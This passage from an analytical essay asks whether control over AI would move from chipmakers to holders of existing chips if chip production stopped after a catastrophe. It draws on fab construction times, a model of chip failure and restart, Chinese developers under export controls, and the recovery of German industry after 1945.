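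The calculation isn't useful for a collapse lasting decades, because it compares a damaged state with the same state's earlier plans. After 20 years, that state might no longer exist and no one might be pursuing those plans. At a loss of 4 per cent a year, a hall that started with 2,300 H100s would still have about 1,000 working after 20 years, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in four months. Its new owners would also need about 1.6 megawatts of steady power, several trillion tokens of text and someone who had learned how to train a model.

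## Would leadership pass from chipmakers to holders of chips?

Chipmakers have power over AI because every developer who wants to grow has to buy from them. When chips are short, Nvidia chooses which customers to serve first. Nvidia depends on TSMC, which earns 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, according to Insurance Journal (2026). If production stopped, neither company would have much to allocate, and the people with working chips would decide who could use them.

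The closest thing to a published statement of this idea is a footnote in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a blog post about how a war over Taiwan could affect AI. The footnote tentatively suggests that if cyberattacks and retaliation left nobody making chips, the United States might have an advantage because of its larger stock.

### Stock and flow

Chipmakers had sold about 31 million H100e by the middle of 2026, about 19 million of them in the previous twelve months. Sales had grown so quickly that all the chips sold up to then, including those from earlier years, equaled only about 20 months of production at the latest year's rate.

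Holders gain very little from such a stock while the fabs are running. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips that supplied all of it in mid-2026 would supply 38 per cent a year later and 15 per cent after two years, even if none of them broke. Failures hardly matter at this rate of growth, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. If the fabs stopped, the surviving chips would still supply all the world's AI computing power, and each failure would make the rest scarcer.

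Current rents give some idea of how valuable chips would be if they became scarce. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If all of that were for the 300,000 H100e in Colossus 1, the rent would be $50,000 per H100e a year, more than an H100 cost to buy. The actual rent per H100e is lower because the deal includes chips in Colossus 2, and Anthropic may be paying a large premium. But SpaceXAI got this price while fabs were producing more chips than ever.

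### How long a new fab takes

VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, studied about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The fabs took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, not counting permits and planning. Japan was fastest at 584 days, while the United States average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. VerWey gives two to four years as the typical total.

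Those averages include many simple fabs, and all the builders could buy from a working world economy. Leading fabs tend to take longer. TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, after a delay that TrendForce puts at a year, even though it had its own engineers and all its suppliers were in business. Intel planned to open a fab in Ohio in 2025 but has postponed it until 2030 or later, though money was a large part of the reason.

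Equipping and supplying a fab is harder than constructing the building. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and a single machine fills 40 freight containers. Zeiss in Germany makes their mirrors. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings, and other firms supply ultra-pure wafers and gases. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* attributes about 35 per cent of the average cost of production over a fab's life to equipment and another 25 per cent to materials. A fab therefore needs constant deliveries as well as a large initial investment, and VerWey warns that many of the materials have a short shelf life, which limits stockpiling.

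Fabs also need large, uninterrupted supplies of water and electricity. A modern one uses around 19 million litres of water a day and, according to VerWey, can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung, NXP and Infineon had to shut fabs there for several weeks, and Samsung alone lost over $270 million. After a nuclear war, a fab would need a more reliable grid than a data centre, because a training run can be paused but an interruption may ruin half-finished wafers.

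Even a working fab can't make an AI chip by itself. The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Another factory then has to join the processor and memory on a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC has done most of this packaging in Taiwan. The first Blackwell wafer from its Arizona fab, shown in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan to be made into finished chips.

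Estimates of the recovery time after a war over Taiwan vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* mentions one estimate that other manufacturers would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world processor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The longer estimate accounts for the loss of engineering skill as well as buildings. If the engineers escaped and ASML kept shipping machines, a recovery time closer to 20 months would be plausible. If a nuclear war also hit the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, even 15 years might be optimistic.

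### What the remaining fabs could make

WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a company that sells supply-chain data, puts about 90 per cent of the production of leading AI chips in Taiwan, 6 per cent in South Korea, 3 per cent in the United States and 1 per cent in China. Insurance Journal puts Taiwan's share at only 62 per cent, but its figure covers all of the most advanced processors. By WireScreen's figures, losing Taiwan would cut production of leading AI chips to about a tenth of its previous level if the other fabs could still get supplies and packaging.

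China shows what an industry without the newest tools can do. American export controls keep EUV machines from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and wastes more chips. Epoch AI finds that SMIC's best mass-production process fits half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. Huawei's most powerful AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100 and has similar memory speed. Huawei can't get enough HBM, so it also makes a version with cheaper, slower memory that works well for reading a long prompt but less well for writing the answer.

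So a damaged industry could probably make useful AI chips years before it could make another Blackwell, but those chips would need a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses older Ascend chips, has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts for its computers. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, about three times what a rack of Blackwells needs for the same computing power. For some years after a catastrophe, the best chips in the world might be those made before it, and anyone short of power would prefer them to new ones.

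Most of the world's other fabs make simpler chips for cars, medical devices and power equipment, and couldn't switch to AI chips without new machines. Survivors would also badly need these simpler chips. Industries that use chips directly account for almost $6 trillion of the world's production, according to Insurance Journal. If a fab could make either kind, a government might well give AI chips the lowest priority, which would prolong the advantage of people who already had them.

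### When new chips would outnumber old ones

The holders' advantage ends roughly when the chips made after the catastrophe add up to as much computing power as the old ones still working. The date can be estimated from four assumptions:

- The old stock equals 1.5 years of pre-catastrophe output.
- A share *s* of the stock survives.
- Production restarts at a constant share *r* of its old level.
- All chips, old and new, fail at 9 per cent a year, which corresponds to a continuous rate λ of about 0.094.

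Measured in years of old output, the surviving stock after *t* years is 1.5*s* × e^(−λ*t*), and the new stock is (*r* ÷ λ) × (1 − e^(−λ*t*)). They are equal when

*t* = (1 ÷ λ) × ln(1 + 1.5λ*s* ÷ *r*)

If production restarts after a delay of *D* years, the old stock has shrunk to e^(−λ*D*) of its original size before the first new chip appears. The table gives the time from the catastrophe to the crossover, including the delay.

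| Old stock that survives | Output after restart | Restart at once | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10% | 9.3 years | 10.7 | 11.7 | 14.7 |
| All of it | 50% | 2.6 years | 5.0 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| A tenth | 10% | 1.4 years | 4.1 | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| A tenth | 50% | 0.3 years | 3.2 | 5.2 | 10.1 |

A delay in restarting production postpones the crossover by less than its own length, because old chips keep failing in the meantime. With the whole stock intact and output at 10 per cent, a five-year delay moves the crossover by only 2.4 years, but for those five years the holders would have all the AI chips in the world. If only a tenth of the stock survived, the timing of the crossover would depend almost entirely on the delay, because even a small amount of new production would soon overtake the few chips that were left.

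The failure studies suggest that the 9 per cent failure rate is probably too high. If 4 per cent of chips fail each year, the crossover comes after nearly 12 years, assuming the whole stock, 10 per cent output and no delay.

Other assumptions overstate the holders' strength. Chipmakers would be adding capacity as fast as they could, so output would hardly stay constant. If it restarted at 10 per cent and doubled every year, the crossover would come after a little over three years rather than nine.

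The formula also treats the holders as one group, although they would be rivals unless a government made them pool their chips. A chipmaker producing a tenth of the output in the year to mid-2026 would make about 1.9 million H100e in its first year. If it sold them all to one customer, that customer would have slightly more computing power than OpenAI was using in December 2025. At a constant 10 per cent, new chips would match Google's holdings, about a quarter of the stock, in just over three years. The chipmakers would therefore start to regain influence long before the new chips outnumbered all the old ones.

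### Who would gain

The table is a judgement based on the earlier sections, since nobody has studied how each kind of holder would do.

| Holder | Loss of the leading fabs | Nuclear war | Severe pandemic | Decades of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Gain most, through higher rents | Lose any site their staff can't reach or defend | Gain if enough technicians survive | Probably no longer exist |
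| Host states | Gain the power to ration or seize chips | The least damaged gain most | Gain if they can keep the grid running | Gain only by rebuilding industry |
| Armies | Gain priority access | Gain by guarding sites and fuel | Gain where civil government fails | Gain little from dead hardware |
| Laboratories that rent | Safe until their contracts end, then squeezed | Lose their chips but may keep their staff | Keep access while networks and payments work | Lose everything except what they published |
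| Universities | Gain a little, since they own their chips | Gain if they are far from targets | Gain if staff and students stay | Libraries matter more than chips |

If only the fabs are lost, cloud companies gain because they can keep their chips and charge more to rent them out. But if five companies charged hospitals and the army whatever they liked, the government would be tempted to take control of the chips. Most of the world's chips are in the United States, so the American government could gain more than any company if it was prepared to use its powers.

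Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. China also holds far fewer AI chips, about 3 million H100e to America's 22 million, but its own fabs might survive a war that destroyed Taiwan's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 880,000 H100e in 2026. If China kept up that rate, the United States made no chips and 9 per cent of all chips failed each year, China's stock would match America's in about 12 years. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 alone, which would cut the time to a few years.

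The assumption that America would make no chips is pessimistic. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that the United States would keep TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever Intel can produce, and that the balance would depend on which country's production grew faster. Leadership would then still depend on making chips, and the American stock would mainly give the United States time to expand production.

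After a nuclear war, countries that play little part in AI today could become its leaders. In the hypothetical scenario in the third section, about two-thirds of the surviving 8 million H100e are outside the United States and China, in countries that together had 18 per cent of the stock before the war.

Universities would start with relatively few chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the share of AI supercomputing held by governments and universities has fallen as companies have built larger clusters. But a university with 40 H100s could run the largest open model, and it would have technicians and people able to teach others. If the big data centres had burned, that might be enough to make it the best AI laboratory in the country for a while.

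### The argument for holders, and what stands in the way

The argument that leadership would pass to holders is that chips would be the one ingredient of AI that survivors could neither copy nor make. A group with 100,000 H100e could train models that a group with the same files and two dozen chips could only run and adapt, and the smaller group couldn't buy enough chips to catch up. Until new chips became available, the difference between the two groups would depend almost entirely on how many chips each held on the day of the catastrophe.

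This works only where there is electricity to spare. By the earlier estimates, 100,000 H100s need as much electricity as about 130,000 homes, while VerWey's figure for a leading fab is 50,000 homes. A government with that much power could instead run two fabs, which would make chips for everything from tractors to telephones. If it had the fabs and the supplies to run them, it would be strange to choose the cluster. Most damaged countries would have no fab, and there the cluster would compete for electricity with water pumps and hospitals.

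Chipmakers would still have their engineers. Much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in the knowledge of a fairly small number of people, and holders who wanted more chips would need to feed, pay and protect these engineers. The engineers could ask for a lot in return, such as immediate computing time or a say in who received the first new chips. Holders would have strong reason to make a deal early, since their position would weaken each year. The two groups might then share leadership, at least in a country that had both.

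Force could override any of these arrangements. The army that guarded a data centre could take it, and a rival that couldn't capture it could wreck it with a few drones, as the attacks in the Gulf and Russia showed. Fabs could be seized or wrecked too, but a captured fab is worth less without its staff. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China would probably struggle to get TSMC's employees to cooperate after an invasion. Captured standard Nvidia servers are easier to use because many more people know how to run them, so in a violent world the advantage would go to whoever had the most soldiers.

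### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have worked with stockpiled chips, weakened versions that Nvidia made for them, smuggled chips and domestic ones. This is the closest case to a large AI industry working with a deliberately restricted chip supply.

They did well with it, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 showed. TIME cites a Stanford analysis which found that more than half of the researchers behind R1 had never left China to study or work, so the skill was largely home-grown. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes Chinese models catching up on benchmarks while the United States keeps a large lead in total computing power. China had about a seventh of America's computing power. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so Epoch AI's estimate that open models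 trail closed ones by four months is a rough guide to how far behind China was.

That is evidence against the strong version of the holders' case, in which whoever has the most chips automatically leads. Chips seem to have mattered more for how many people the companies could serve. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower Chinese prices may explain part of the gap.

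DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but according to Epoch AI, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips. Chips are of little use for training without mature software and people who know their faults. Survivors with unfamiliar accelerators could face the same problem and have no Nvidia chips to go back to.

Software for Chinese chips may be improving. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips have begun to run popular models and power some training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If each chip did half the work of an H100, the cluster would in theory have enough computing power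 to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five days. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training and will use domestic ones, at extra cost, when they can't get them.

Huawei's memory supply is a closer parallel to a surviving stock. Before American controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stacks to run out in 2026, so the stockpile would have kept production going for about two years. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

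The comparison is imperfect in several ways, most of which made things easier for Chinese developers than they would be for survivors. Chinese developers kept getting new chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, and Chinese companies could rent more abroad. They had reliable electricity and plenty of engineers. They could also copy leading companies abroad, while survivors at the front of the field would have no one ahead of them to copy.

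The Chinese companies faced a difficulty that chip holders would not face after a worldwide halt in production. While they waited, their rivals were buying millions of new chips, so a Chinese stockpile lost relative value every month.

### German factories after 1945

Much of Germany's industrial equipment outlasted the Second World War. Teams from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey examined bombed plants and found that machine tools often remained usable in factories whose buildings had been wrecked. Germany had also bought many new machines during the war. The economist Rolf Krengel, whose estimates historians have widely used, put the industrial capital in what became West Germany at about a fifth larger in 1945 than in 1936, despite the bombing.

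Production nevertheless collapsed. In 1946 the American and British zones made about a third of what they had made in 1936, and West German output didn't pass the 1936 level until around 1950. The machines were there, but coal was short, the railways and bridges were broken, workers were hungry and hardly anyone trusted the currency. Output rose quickly after a currency reform in June 1948. Holders of AI chips might similarly be unable to use most of their equipment until the grid and the economy recovered.

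The occupying armies decided what happened to much of the equipment, not the factory owners. Soviet forces stripped hundreds of factories in their zone and sent the machines east, where some rusted beside railway lines because nobody could install them. American troops moved about 80 managers and scientists west from Jena, the home of the optics company Zeiss, before handing the town over in the summer of 1945. The Soviets later took most of the machinery and some of the remaining specialists. Those who had gone west started again with very little at Oberkochen, and the company they built there now makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines. The Jena works also recovered, because much of its workforce was still there.

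The Zeiss case favours the chipmakers, because machines were quicker to replace than skilled people. But it is only one company, and the Oberkochen group had American support and could buy new equipment within a few years. West Germany also received food, raw materials and Marshall Plan money from the United States, whose factories the war had left undamaged. After a global catastrophe, there might be no undamaged country to provide such help.

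Machine tools also differ from AI chips in ways that affect how long an advantage lasts. A good lathe from 1940 could still be working in 1970, and a machine shop could make many of its own spare parts, or even most of another lathe. H100s can help engineers design new chips but can't make them. Their owners would have to wait for a working fab, and by then a large share of the H100s might have failed.
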